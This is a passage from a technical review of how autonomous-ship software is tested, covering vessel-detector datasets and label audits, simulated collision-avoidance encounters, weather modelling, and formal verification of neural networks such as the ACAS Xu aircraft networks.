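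To test a range requirement directly, the developer could send a small boat with a satellite receiver towards the ship from several directions. For each run, the developer would record the distance at which the software established a track that it then kept. The developer would have to repeat the runs in different seas and light, and count the runs in which the software never detected the boat.

### Results by weather, vessel size and place

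*WUTDet* compares 20 detectors on the same data. The best had an AP50–95 of 71.8 overall, 88.4 for large objects and 56.7 for small ones, meaning those that cover fewer than 32 by 32 pixels. Its results by condition are harder to interpret:

| Condition | Pictures | AP50–95 of the best detector |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 14,688 | 71.9 |
| Fog | 3,380 | 72.9 |
| Low light | 578 | 72.9 |
| Glare | 900 | 70.7 |
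| Rain | 694 | 65.5 |

Every detector in the paper's table scores higher in fog than in normal conditions, although the text describes fog as lowering performance. One likely reason is that annotators label only what they can see. Fog hides distant ships from annotators as well as detectors, so those ships are not counted as misses, and the ships that remain are closer and easier to detect. The fog pictures contain an average of 2.9 labelled ships, compared with 4.0 in normal conditions. The researchers also discarded badly blurred frames. A safety test in fog therefore needs a record of the real traffic from another source, such as radar, AIS or boats with satellite receivers.

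The same study shows how much a detector's score can fall on unfamiliar images. On a second test set of 3,276 images, drawn from the study's own data and two older collections, WaterScenes and WSODD, the best detector's AP fell from 71.8 to 46.3. The drop was probably larger on the older collections alone, because the detector had been trained on the study's own data. Part of the drop may reflect differences in how boxes were drawn rather than missed ships. Versions of the same detector trained on WSODD and WaterScenes scored lower, at 31.9 and 25.4 respectively.

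In a much smaller study, *Frame-to-Panorama Localization and Context-Aware Sampling for Scene-Specific Ship Detection* (2026) trained a detector for a movable camera at one marina, using 220 labelled pictures. The researchers divided the pictures into five groups, kept each video sequence within one group, and tested on each group in turn. The average AP50 was 94.8 and the recall 89.7 per cent, with little variation between groups. The detector still sometimes missed larger vessels of kinds absent from its training pictures, vessels in extreme sun glare, and ships so close that they filled half the frame. The consistent results are good evidence of how the detector performs at that marina, but all five groups share the same background and traffic, so the results do not show how it would perform at another port.

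Moving a detector to new waters does not always reduce its performance much. *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness on Inland Waterways* (2025) trained detectors on satellite pictures of the Lower Mississippi and tested them on other waterways, where performance typically fell by 2 to 5 per cent. But satellite pictures show every vessel from above at a similar distance, while a ship's camera records vessels from the side, at any distance and against changing backgrounds. The coaster's developer should therefore expect results closer to those of *WUTDet*, and should test in both countries' ports.

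Large vessels can be difficult as well. In the *MMUSV-Sim* simulation, most methods did best on vessels of 10 to 30 metres and worst on those of 100 metres or more. Detection using a single boat's lidar had an AP50 of only 30.5 on the longest group, because the lidar often measured just part of the hull and the network had to estimate where the ship ended. For collision avoidance, an error in the position of a tanker's bow can be as serious as a missed buoy.

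Combining a camera with radar may reduce the effects of bad weather. *WS-DETR* (2025), a detector that does this, achieved an AP50 of 85.7 in poor light and 84.9 in poor weather on the WaterScenes dataset, 3.6 and 2.5 points higher than the best competing detector. This is a useful gain, but the comparison does not include detection distances.

The *WUTDet* categories do not include sea state, although waves can hide small craft and move the camera. In BSH's trials, waves, rain and spray sometimes left the light on a man-overboard device visible for only a split second. *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation* (2026) found that severe weather made a simulated radar's estimates of other vessels less certain, which triggered avoiding manoeuvres too early. In traffic, an unnecessary turn can create a new encounter with another vessel.

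### What the public data sets lack

Developers and independent testers both use public data sets. The figures below come from the comparison in *WUTDet*, which applies one definition of a small object throughout.

| Data set | Images | Classes | Small objects | Source of the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMD (2017) | 20,367 | 10 | 10.1% | Shore and ship cameras near Singapore |
| SeaShips, public part (2018) | 7,000 | 6 | 0.2% | Port surveillance cameras |
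| WSODD (2021) | 7,467 | 14 | 13.6% | Ports, coasts and open water |
| WaterScenes (2023) | 54,120 | 7 | 26.3% | Camera paired with radar |
| MVDD13 (2024) | 35,474 | 13 | 0.5% | Collected for uncrewed craft |
| WUTDet (2026) | 100,576 | 1 | 34.8% | Port supply vessel near Zhoushan, China |

In SeaShips and MVDD13, more than nine objects in ten are large, so a high score on either is weak evidence that a detector can find distant vessels. *WUTDet* has many more small objects but labels them all "ship", and gives two reasons for doing so. The first, that the type of ship is not critical for avoiding collisions, is wrong for the coaster, whose duty towards a fishing boat differs from its duty towards another motor vessel. The second is stronger, that many of the objects are too small for an annotator to recognise the type reliably. A detector working from the same pixels would probably struggle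 too, so the planner needs a safe response to a vessel whose type is still unknown. Even the label "fishing vessel" would not settle the coaster's duty, which depends on whether the boat is engaged in fishing at the time.

Other objects have received less attention. In 2023, Schmid and colleagues found no sufficiently comprehensive labelled data for buoys, obstacles or navigation aids. Yet under the performance standard IMO adopted in 2000, night vision equipment was already meant to help crews detect floating logs, oil drums, containers and whales.

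Pictures of empty sea are also useful for testing. *WUTDet* excludes pictures without ships, which makes sense for training but prevents a tester from measuring false alarms on open water. At five frames per second, a detector that raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 empty frames would raise 18 an hour, and an officer might soon stop paying attention to it.

### Checking the data themselves

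The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) submitted *Data quality and management for the safety of MASS* (2024) to IMO while IMO was drafting the MASS Code. It recommends that designers choose measurable dimensions of data quality, such as completeness, accuracy and timeliness, and record an acceptance criterion for each. The ship should then measure its data against these criteria at regular intervals. For the coaster's camera, that could mean checking how many frames arrive and how old they are. The submission does not mention training data or labels, and a frame that arrives complete and on time can still show a kayak that the network never learned to detect.

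Bureau Veritas's guidance note NI692 also recommends that training data represent real operating conditions "as far as possible", that people with relevant expertise label them, and that others cross-check the labels. The note advises recording known biases as well. In its examples, the developer notes that most pictures were taken in daylight, while the operational envelope includes operation at night. A surveyor who compares the two entries can ask for separate night-time results. NI692 doesn't specify how many night pictures would be enough.

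Counting pictures is a poor way to verify coverage of the ODD, because many of them can come from a short stretch of video. The *WUTDet* researchers kept one frame every one to five seconds. If low-light pictures are as common in the training set as in the rest of the collection, there are about 2,900 of them in total, which could come from as little as 48 minutes of video. The developer should instead count separate encounters, voyages and places for each condition in the ODD, and for combinations such as rain at night.

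Labels need one audit for wrong boxes and another for missing ones. If an expert checks 500 randomly chosen boxes and finds 10 wrong, the error rate is probably between 1 and 4 per cent. This check cannot find vessels that have no box. To estimate how many there are, two people can label the same pictures independently. Suppose one marks 90 vessels, the other marks 80, and 72 vessels are on both lists. If their misses are unrelated, the estimated total is 90 × 80 / 72 = 100. Together they marked 98, so about two are missing from both lists. The true number missed is probably higher, because some vessels, such as a kayak in glare, are hard for both people to see.

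Test data must also be independent of training data. NI692 recommends that the training set share no instances with the other sets, but this would still allow the near-identical video frames mentioned earlier to be split between training and test sets. The marina study was stricter and kept each video sequence within one set. To estimate performance in a new port, the developer has to keep all pictures from at least one port out of training. *WUTDet* describes balancing its three sets by object size and type of scene but does not mention keeping each video within one set, so the scores on its own test set may be too high.

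Synthetic pictures can fill gaps in training data and help testers search for weaknesses, especially in situations that are dangerous to stage, but they are weaker evidence of performance at sea. *Why Domain Matters* (2026), a study of underwater detection, warns that test conditions created by changing a picture's style may not correspond to real physical conditions. Fog, for example, reduces contrast more for distant objects than for near ones. If visibility is the distance at which contrast drops to 5 per cent of its original value, an object at half that distance keeps about 22 per cent, and one at a quarter of it keeps about 47 per cent. A uniform grey layer over the picture would wrongly reduce contrast equally at all three distances. The developer should compare real and synthetic pictures of the same conditions and check that the detector fails on the same kinds of vessel in both.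 People may also deliberately manipulate a detector's inputs, which requires separate security tests.

### Frames that fail together

The conditions that cause a detector to miss a vessel, such as glare or an unusual hull, usually last much longer than one frame, so a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next more likely. Suppose the detector misses vessels in 10 per cent of frames, and the coaster's camera records 50 frames in ten seconds. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing a vessel in all 50 would be 0.1^50, or practically zero. The actual chance is usually much higher.

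| How the misses occur | Miss rate per frame | Vessels missed in all 50 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, for every vessel | 10% | Practically none |
| In half the frames, for one vessel in five | 10% | Practically none |
| In every frame, for one vessel in ten | 10% | 10% |

The three detectors have the same recall per frame, but the third fails to detect one vessel in ten in any frame. The vessels it misses could all be kayaks. A faster camera would not help, and a second camera facing the same glare would help very little.

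Correlation also makes a test set smaller than it looks. If each encounter contributes n frames and the correlation between the results of any two of them is ρ, then for estimating the average miss rate, the frames are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 50 frames and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. A test set of 1,000 frames from 20 encounters would then be worth about 39 independent frames, and its confidence interval would be about five times as wide as one calculated from 1,000.

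The developer should therefore count results by encounter, recording for each one whether the software established a lasting track before the vessel came within the required distance. If it did so in 34 of 40 approaches by a kayak, the miss rate for the requirement is 15 per cent, regardless of how many individual frames the detector got right.

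## Testing navigation software in simulated encounters

A navigation planner's commands change the situation it must respond to next. If it turns the ship, the other ship's bearing and distance change. Recorded tracks cannot show how an encounter would have continued after a different turn, so developers test planners mainly in simulators, where the software steers a virtual ship through virtual traffic.

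### How researchers have tested planners

In their review, Porres and colleagues also tallied how researchers tested their algorithms. Their database search for papers from 2010 to 2020 returned 427, of which 132 remained after screening.

| Test reported | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, with 1 to 12 encounters | 86 | 65% |
| Real or model boat | 3 | 2% |
| None | 43 | 33% |

Researchers usually set up the encounters by hand and often chose standard situations, such as overtaking or crossing. Since fewer than half of the papers addressed the COLREGs, many of the tests probably did not check for breaches of the rules. These are academic papers, and manufacturers may test more than they publish. But the search found only papers that used a word such as "testing", "simulation" or "safety", so it may have missed some that reported no tests.

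Methods have improved since then, but it is less clear whether ordinary practice has. In 2025, *A Review of Research on Autonomous Collision Avoidance Performance Testing* described three stages of development: tests of single ships against the COLREGs, joint tests of several algorithms, and the current move to combine virtual and real tests. Chang, Wijeratne and colleagues (2024), in *COLREG and MASS*, compared 32 papers from 2018 to 2022 with 53 collision-avoidance functions on a conventional ship and found the research fragmented. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Research into the evaluation method of an intelligent collision avoidance algorithm*, reported that there is still no unified standard for evaluating collision-avoidance systems. Two developers can therefore both report success after tests of very different difficulty.

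Even a careful test can cover a narrow range of encounters. *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) tested its planner's compliance in a head-on meeting and in crossings from each side, and varied the other ship's angles by up to 5 degrees. This gives a success rate for each situation, which is better than a single run. But the variations barely reach the usual boundary between head-on and crossing, where a planner is most likely to confuse the two. The compliance tests also included no overtaking and no small vessels.

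### Building and scoring an encounter

Frey, Kargén and Varró (2025), in *Assessing Scene Generation Techniques for Testing COLREGS-Compliance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles*, divide a test into an oracle, which judges the result, and a *scenario*, which gives the starting position and velocity of every vessel and the paths of the other ships. For the coaster, a tester would work roughly as follows:

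1. Choose what to vary, such as the other ship's distance, bearing, course and speed, and set a range for each.
2. Pick one value from each range and place the ships.
3. Run the simulator. At each step it calculates what the sensors would report, gives this to the planner, and moves the ships according to a model of their dynamics.
4. Score the run for risk of collision and for compliance with the rules.
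5. Use the scores to choose the next scenario.

The second step wastes most runs if the tester places ships at random. Suppose the other ship starts six miles away and its motion relative to the coaster has a random direction. It will pass within half a mile only if that direction is within 4.8 degrees of the line to the coaster, which happens in about one case in 38. Of 6,000 random scenarios, only about 160 would require the planner to act in order to stay half a mile clear.

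The tester can avoid this by working backwards from the closest approach. If r_CPA is the other ship's relative position at that moment and v is its relative velocity, the starting position is:

r_start = r_CPA − v × TCPA

For a collision after 15 minutes with v = (−12, −12), this gives (3, 3), the starting position in the earlier crossing example.

In the fourth step, the temporal-logic margins described earlier are more useful than a pass-or-fail result. A ship that clears another by 0.51 miles meets a half-mile requirement, but it would probably fail in a slightly harder encounter. The tester should also score distance and compliance separately, because a good distance score could otherwise hide a breach of the rules, such as a turn to port that still leaves the ship well clear.

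The tester still has to choose the limits. Chang and colleagues cite a textbook guideline that a stand-on ship crossing in open sea should not let the give-way ship come within about 12 times its own length. That is 0.6 miles for a 90-metre coaster and 1.9 miles for a 300-metre ship, so a single half-mile limit would suit the coaster much better than the larger ship.

Testing every combination of encounter parameters soon becomes impractical. With ten values each for the other ship's distance, bearing, course and speed, and for the coaster's own speed, there are 100,000 scenarios. At one second per run, they would take about 28 hours. A third ship adds four more parameters, which raises the total to a billion scenarios and the running time to nearly 32 years on the same computer. Testers can run many simulations in parallel, but a fourth ship would multiply the number of scenarios by another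 10,000.

### Two ways to search for failures

One alternative is to choose scenarios based on earlier test results. In *Scenario-based Testing of a Ship Collision Avoidance System*, Porres, Azimi and Lilius (2020) use a second neural network, separate from the planner, to select scenarios that it predicts may lead to an unacceptable risk of collision or a clear breach of the COLREGs. The simulator runs these scenarios, and the results train the selecting network, so its predictions should improve as testing continues.

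In an earlier method for testing driver-assistance systems, engineers first ran simulations to train networks that approximate the scores, then used those networks to search for hard cases. Porres and colleagues combined the two phases to reduce the number of simulations needed.

They tried the method on a planner trained by reinforcement learning, aiming to create 6,000 scenarios with different starting situations. Porres and colleagues later reported in their review that most of the scenarios were challenging. This is good evidence that the search makes good use of its runs. But the share of challenging scenarios describes the test set rather than the planner's safety, and reaching the target of 6,000 is no reason to think that the search has found every kind of failure.

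A search like this can also become repetitive. If the first failures all involve a ferry cutting across the bow, the selecting network may learn to select mostly ferry scenarios and produce thousands of variations that expose the same weakness. The tester should therefore group failures by cause and reserve some runs for scenarios the network would have rejected.

Torben and colleagues, mentioned earlier for their use of temporal-logic margins, designed a search that tries to cover a whole range of scenarios. *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (2022) uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the margin in untested scenarios from the results of similar ones and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The method runs scenarios where the predicted margin is low or the uncertainty is high.

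The invented numbers below show how this could work for a requirement to pass at least half a mile clear. The last column is a cautious estimate, equal to the predicted margin minus two standard deviations.

| Untested scenario | Predicted margin, miles | Standard deviation | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Scenario A has the lowest predicted margin, but similar tests have already made that prediction fairly certain. A tester who used the cautious estimate would run B next. If B passed with a margin of 0.35, the model's uncertainty about B and similar scenarios would fall, and the search would move to other scenarios.

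The search stops when it finds a scenario that violates the requirement, or when it has covered the whole parameter range to a chosen level of confidence. The second outcome supports a much stronger claim than a fixed number of runs. In a case study, the method tested the collision-avoidance system of a small high-speed vessel against requirements for safe distance, mission completion and compliance with the COLREGs. It completed verification in a feasible time and found violations that would have been difficult to detect by hand or by brute force.

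The confidence level depends on the statistical model being right about how quickly the margin can change between similar scenarios. Suppose that at exactly 5 degrees the planner switches from treating an encounter as head-on to treating it as a crossing. The margin may jump there, and a failure confined to half a degree could lie between two tested courses that both passed comfortably. The tester should add runs around any such boundary in the rules or the code. The confidence level also applies only to the parameters the tester varied, so a search over courses and speeds in calm water does not cover waves.

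The two methods suit different stages. During development, a large collection of failures helps engineers see what the planner gets wrong. A surveyor assessing the final version needs to know how it performs across the whole range of encounters, which the Gaussian process can estimate if its assumptions hold. A developer who adds failed scenarios to the planner's training data must reserve others for testing, for the same reason that test images are kept separate from training images.

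### Which encounters the tests cover

According to *Formal Specification of Scenarios*, research on scenario-based testing for autonomous ships has focused mainly on choosing scenarios and running large numbers of them. *Automatic traffic scenarios generation for autonomous ships collision avoidance system testing* warns that trust in the results depends on coverage as well as the number of scenarios. Its method spreads scenarios across the chosen ranges with Sobol sequences, which fill a space more evenly than random points, and then uses predefined rules to pick out the hazardous ones.

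Recorded traffic can show which encounters happen on a particular route. Guo, Bolbot and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of hazardous encounter scenarios using AIS data*, used one month of tracks from the Singapore Strait. They identified hazardous encounters between several ships, grouped them according to the COLREGs, and chose the lowest- and highest-risk encounters to represent each group. This keeps the test set small, but a planner that handles both extremes could still fail in an encounter of intermediate risk.

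Replaying recorded tracks creates another problem because the tracks already reflect the officers' decisions. Suppose the coaster's developer replaces one recorded ship with the coaster. If another ship turned early to avoid the original vessel, it will make the same turn in the simulator whatever the coaster does, and that turn may remove the danger before the planner has to act. The developer can instead start the simulation from the ships' positions before anyone turned and let simulated officers control the other ships. Even then, AIS records contain few kayaks, and one month of tracks may miss a seasonal fishery.

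*From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios* (2026) uses generative AI to turn recorded tracks into dangerous encounters. It observes that scenario generators commonly mix the task of making ships move realistically with the task of making the encounter a useful test. Keeping these tasks separate would let a surveyor check for impossible turns without judging whether the encounter tests the right rule.

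Encounters with several ships are well suited to search because the number of combinations grows quickly and the rules assign duties only to pairs of ships. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) varies the waypoints of the other ships and looks for routes that end in a collision. The software under test can't account for all the threatening ships at once and deals with them in order of priority. This known weakness is a useful check on the search, because a search that failed to expose it could hardly be trusted to find unknown weaknesses.

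A search that controls the other ships can also produce collisions that no planner could avoid, for example by turning a tanker into the coaster at 200 metres. Before counting a collision against the planner, the tester should check whether any manoeuvre the coaster could make, starting when the danger became apparent, would have prevented it.

Testers can also assess coverage after the runs. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) does this for aircraft, using simulations that earlier studies had made for other purposes. Each run began about 55 seconds before the closest approach, and the aircraft under test started its avoidance manoeuvre at about 30 seconds. The coaster would need longer runs, because its crossing example requires a turn 6.8 minutes before the predicted collision. Its developer could assess coverage in the same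 way, by dividing the ODD into ranges of bearing, speed, visibility and number of ships and counting the runs in each combination. If 5,000 of 6,000 scenarios were overtakings, the developer could test the empty combinations next.

### Bad weather in the simulator

The clearest recent attempt to add weather to simulated encounters comes from Texas A&M University and the American Bureau of Shipping, a classification society that supported the work. *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation* describes a simulator in which testers set rain, fog and sea state separately on scales from 0 to 10, with a rain setting of 10 equal to 100 millimetres an hour. The simulator calculates how much rain and fog weaken a radar echo, then adds random errors to the measured position and speed of other ships. It also uses depth charts of Houston and Los Angeles,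 so the planner has to treat shallow water as an obstacle.

The published test takes place in a simulated Port of Los Angeles and uses one of the 22 Imazu encounters, a standard set for testing collision avoidance. One ship crosses the autonomous ship's path while another approaches head-on. All three are 175-metre container ships travelling at about 19 knots.

| Weather and radar | Closest distance to crossing ship | Closest distance to head-on ship |
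|---|---|---|
| Ideal, ordinary radar | 606 m | 701 m |
| Moderate, ordinary radar | 607 m | 784 m |
| Severe, ordinary radar | 610 m | 1,137 m |
| Severe, high-power radar | 606 m | 771 m |
| Severe, low-power radar | 605 m | 1,089 m |

The ship's passing distance was greater in severe weather because of the premature manoeuvres mentioned earlier, which took it up to 55 degrees off its course instead of 31.5. A tester who looked only at distance would mistake this for greater safety. The score for a run should therefore include the size and number of course changes, as well as the passing distance.

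The distances also show why the tester has to choose limits before the test. The framework's developers consider these distances safe, but 606 metres is only about 3.5 ship lengths, far below the 12 lengths in the open-sea guideline. Ships may reasonably pass closer near a port, but a developer who lowered the limit for this reason after seeing the results would be fitting it to the planner.

The results also include only one distance for each condition, although the radar errors are random. The ship passed the head-on vessel 48 metres farther away with the ordinary radar than with the low-power one, but repeated runs would be needed to tell whether this difference is due to chance. The planner was a hand-written geometric method rather than a neural network, so the test shows more about what the simulator can do than about learned planners.

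A learned planner can be trained with simulated sensor errors. Lee (2024), in *Robust decision making for the reactive collision avoidance of autonomous ships*, trained a planner by reinforcement learning with different amounts of simulated sensor noise, and gave it the amount of noise as an extra input. This could help the planner react less abruptly to an uncertain position, but it would not help with a kayak that the detector never reports, because the planner would receive no position for it.

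### Finding failures does not give a failure rate

Suppose a search produces 6,000 scenarios for the coaster and the planner fails in 600 of them. Because the search selected hard scenarios, this 10 per cent failure rate does not show how often the planner would fail at sea, which could be once in a hundred encounters or once in a million.

An engineer can fix a dangerous manoeuvre without knowing how often it would occur, but an owner deciding whether to sail needs to know the frequency. Recorded traffic can supply part of this information. Suppose all 600 failures involve a ship that overtakes the coaster and then cuts across its bow, and AIS records show that this happens in one encounter in 500. The developer then draws new scenarios at random from recorded cases of this kind, and the planner fails in 10 per cent of them. If the coaster has 20 encounters a day, this weakness alone would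 cause a failure about every 250 days.

The developer needs the new sample because the search would also have favoured the worst cases within the group, so its 600 failures would overstate the rate. Even with the new sample, the calculation covers only a weakness the search has found. Putting an upper limit on undiscovered failures requires statistical methods and usually far more data.

### How far the simulator can be wrong

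A more basic objection is that the planner may pass in the simulator but fail at sea because the simulator misrepresents the sensors, the ship's motion or how other mariners behave.

The ABS-supported framework shows how hard sensors are to model. It calculates the typical error in a measured distance as

σ = c / (2B√(2 × SNR))

where c is the speed of light, B is the radar's bandwidth and SNR is the strength of the echo relative to the noise. In severe weather, the position error reaches about 60 metres. With the ordinary radar's bandwidth of 20 megahertz, this implies an echo less than a hundredth as strong as the noise. A real radar would probably lose that ship altogether, and a planner that copes with an unsteady position may not cope with a ship that disappears. The noise in the formula is also only the receiver's own, without the false echoes that rain and waves produce.

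Errors in the simulated ship's motion can be equally important. In the earlier crossing example, each minute of delay in the coaster's 30-degree turn reduces the passing distance by about 140 metres. If the real coaster took a minute longer to turn than the simulated one, an encounter that just met the half-mile minimum in simulation would fail at sea. Depth also matters, because many ships turn more slowly in shallow water.

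Other mariners are probably the hardest part of an encounter to model. In the Los Angeles test, the other ships followed predefined courses and speeds, so none reacted to the autonomous ship. A tester can add simulated officers who follow the rules, act late, do nothing or turn the wrong way, and let the search choose among them. Nobody knows exactly how often real officers do each of these things, or how they will behave once they know the other ship is autonomous.

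These problems weaken the evidence from a simulated pass more than the evidence from a simulated failure. Engineers can check a failure by rerunning the encounter with a better model, and many failures, such as turning to port in an ordinary head-on meeting, are errors under any plausible model. The value of a pass depends on how well the simulator represents everything that could have made the encounter harder.

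Dividing the claim into parts can reduce reliance on the simulator. *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification* (Glomsrud, 2024) applies this approach to a ferry's collision avoidance. In contract-based design, each part of a system has a contract that states what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees, and simulation helps to check compliance. The coaster's planner might guarantee a half-mile passing distance on the assumption that reported positions are within 50 metres and no ship disappears for more than ten seconds. The simulator then has to produce errors up to those limits, but does not need to reproduce a rainstorm that might cause them. Engineers would have to show separately, with measurements at sea, that the sensors stay within the limits.

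### From the simulator to the open sea

Porres and colleagues describe a classification by the researcher L. P. Perera that has three levels of testing.

| Level | Ship under test | Other ships |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simulated | Simulated |
| 2 | Full-scale or model ship in restricted waters | Simulated |
| 3 | Real ship in open sea | Real ships |

Level 2 replaces the simulated motion with a real hull, rudder and engine, but any collision is still virtual. It does not test the detector, because the camera cannot see a simulated ship. *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels Integrating Simulation and Physical Vessels* notes that many earlier approaches used real data only to set up the starting scene and simulated the rest. It calls for a two-way link, in which real and simulated vessels affect each other throughout the test.

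Model ships make level 2 much cheaper. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025) describes a testbed that runs the same software in a simulator and a test basin. Researchers have used the basin to test automatic docking with a scale model, but a study that monitored compliance with navigation rules used only the simulator.

Testing on a scale model introduces its own errors. To keep waves in proportion, a model at one twenty-fifth of full size has to move at one fifth of the ship's speed, and events take one fifth of the time. The computer does not run faster, so a planner that takes two seconds to respond on the model behaves like one that takes ten on the ship. Water friction also scales differently from waves, which can change how the model turns.

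Level 3 is the only level that tests the detector, the planner and real mariners together, but crews can't safely stage the most dangerous encounters. *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems* concludes that real-life testing will not be enough without systematic, large-scale simulation. DNV's *Proving the case for simulation-based testing* describes plans for an automatic tool that could run such simulated tests for classification.

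Sea trials are most useful for checking the simulator. After each trial, the developer can repeat the encounter in simulation with the recorded starting positions, wind and waves, then compare the turns and passing distances. If the simulator overstates the passing distance by up to 0.1 miles across ten trials, the developer should require at least 0.6 miles in simulation to support a claim of 0.5 miles at sea, and a longer distance if the trials were all in good weather.

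Little published material is available for such comparisons, since only three of the 132 papers in the mapping study used a real or model boat. The available trials will also tend to be gentler encounters, so the developer has to assume that the simulator's errors are no larger in a hard, last-minute turn. The developer can test part of that assumption without other traffic by having the ship make the same hard turns in open water and comparing its track with the simulated one.

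## What proofs and statistics can guarantee

Tests on pictures and simulated encounters show how a network behaves on the inputs tested. A proof can cover every input in a defined set. Where no proof is possible, statistics can put an upper limit on how often the network fails, provided the test conditions resemble those in service.

### Proving a property for every input

*Formal verification* of a network means proving that its output f(x) has a stated property P for every input x in a set X:

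for all x in X: P(f(x))

The set usually contains infinitely many inputs, so a tool calculates limits on the output for the whole set at once. Take a network with one input and two nodes, where ReLU is the usual name for the function max(0, z):

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x), with x from 0 to 1

Neither node receives a negative number, so y = x + (1 − x) = 1 for every input. Suppose a tool has to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. With plain interval bounds, it calculates that each node's output lies between 0 and 1, adds the limits, and gets a range of 0 to 2 for y. That range is correct but too loose to prove the 1.5 limit, because the calculation ignores that both nodes depend on the same x and can't both reach 1 at once.

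The tool can split the input at 0.5. On the lower half, the first node gives 0 to 0.5 and the second gives 0.5 to 1, so y lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The upper half gives the same limits for y, which proves the property. With k equal pieces, the limits are 1 − 1/k and 1 + 1/k, so proving that y never exceeds 1.01 takes 100 pieces. Cutting each of five inputs into 100 pieces would produce 10 billion combinations.

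Better tools keep track of how each node depends on the input, which in this example gives exactly 1 without any splitting. When they have to split, they often split on whether a node's sum is positive or negative. Once the tool has fixed the sign for every node, the network is a linear formula and easy to check. But 300 nodes have about 10^90 combinations of signs, and the tool must rule out nearly all of them in large groups. If it runs out of time, the property may still be true. To show that the property is false, the tool needs a counterexample, which is an input that violates it.

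### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It originally took its advice from a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns that certified aircraft computers might not have enough memory for it. Researchers compressed the table into 45 neural networks that together needed less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 nodes in six hidden layers. It uses the distance between two aircraft, two angles and two speeds to score five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to either side.

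Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks, most of them on only some of the 45.

| Property | Checks | Proved | Violated | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "clear of conflict" scores below a limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2: in similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advisory | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
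| 3 and 4: no "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead | 84 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| 7: no strong turn when the vertical separation is large | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8: with large vertical separation, "weak left" is followed only by "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10: consistent advice in a particular region | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but this was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The failure of property 8 was a real fault, because the network did not match the table it was meant to reproduce. Simulations had already suggested this mismatch, and the network needed retraining.

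Porres and colleagues say that "several logical requirements" did not hold, but the original figure is two out of ten, and only one of the two mattered. They also mention small input changes that could lead to wrong manoeuvres. Katz and colleagues did find changes that altered the advisory near two of the five points they tested on one network, but such a change is not always an error, because the advice has to change somewhere. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite error, describing the method as if it had proved all ten properties.

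Katz and colleagues acknowledge that rounding errors in the tool's floating-point arithmetic leave even the successful proofs short of a strict guarantee. Each property also concerns a single advisory, so the proofs do not show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. The verification problem is also NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as networks grow. The 41 proofs of property 1 took about 110 hours.

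### How large a network the tools can handle

Since then, tools have become much faster. An annual competition compares them, and eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu property. The best tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

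The largest network had 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, but only 18 problems involved it, and some of these allowed changes to just one pixel. The 400 problems about image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters are a better guide. The best tool left 209 problems unsolved in the whole track, so it must have solved at least 191 of these 400.

Proofs remain hard to obtain even for networks trained to make them easier. One such network classified 84 per cent of small test pictures correctly. For 66 per cent of the pictures, the leading tool proved that the answer would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. When the developers trained the same design for changes of 8 steps, its accuracy fell to 57 per cent and the proven share to 35 per cent.

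The tools also make mistakes. The fourth-placed tool returned 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner returned one such result. The organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that other software can check. Until tools can do this, a surveyor should ask for the same result from a second tool. The proof must also apply to the exact network that will be installed on the ship, because rounding the parameters to 8 bits creates a different network.

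Machinery monitoring may be an easier application than navigation. One group of competition problems uses networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft components from sensor readings. The properties to be verified require, for instance, that the prediction stays within an expected range when the readings are within given ranges. An engineer who knows a ship's engine could write similar properties.

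### Safety nets

Christensen and colleagues accept that a network will make errors, so they store the correct answers alongside it. To build this *safety net*, the developer runs the network on every entry in a reference table and copies the entries the network gets wrong into a smaller lookup table. In service, the software checks the lookup table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there.

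They built safety nets for two simplified, open-source aircraft systems. The system that advises turns uses 40 networks, which are right for 99.65 per cent of the table, and takes up 4.8 megabytes in all. The system that advises climbs and descents uses nine networks, which are right for 97.77 per cent, and takes up 223 megabytes, nearly all for the lookup table. A full table for the aircraft system would need at least four gigabytes.

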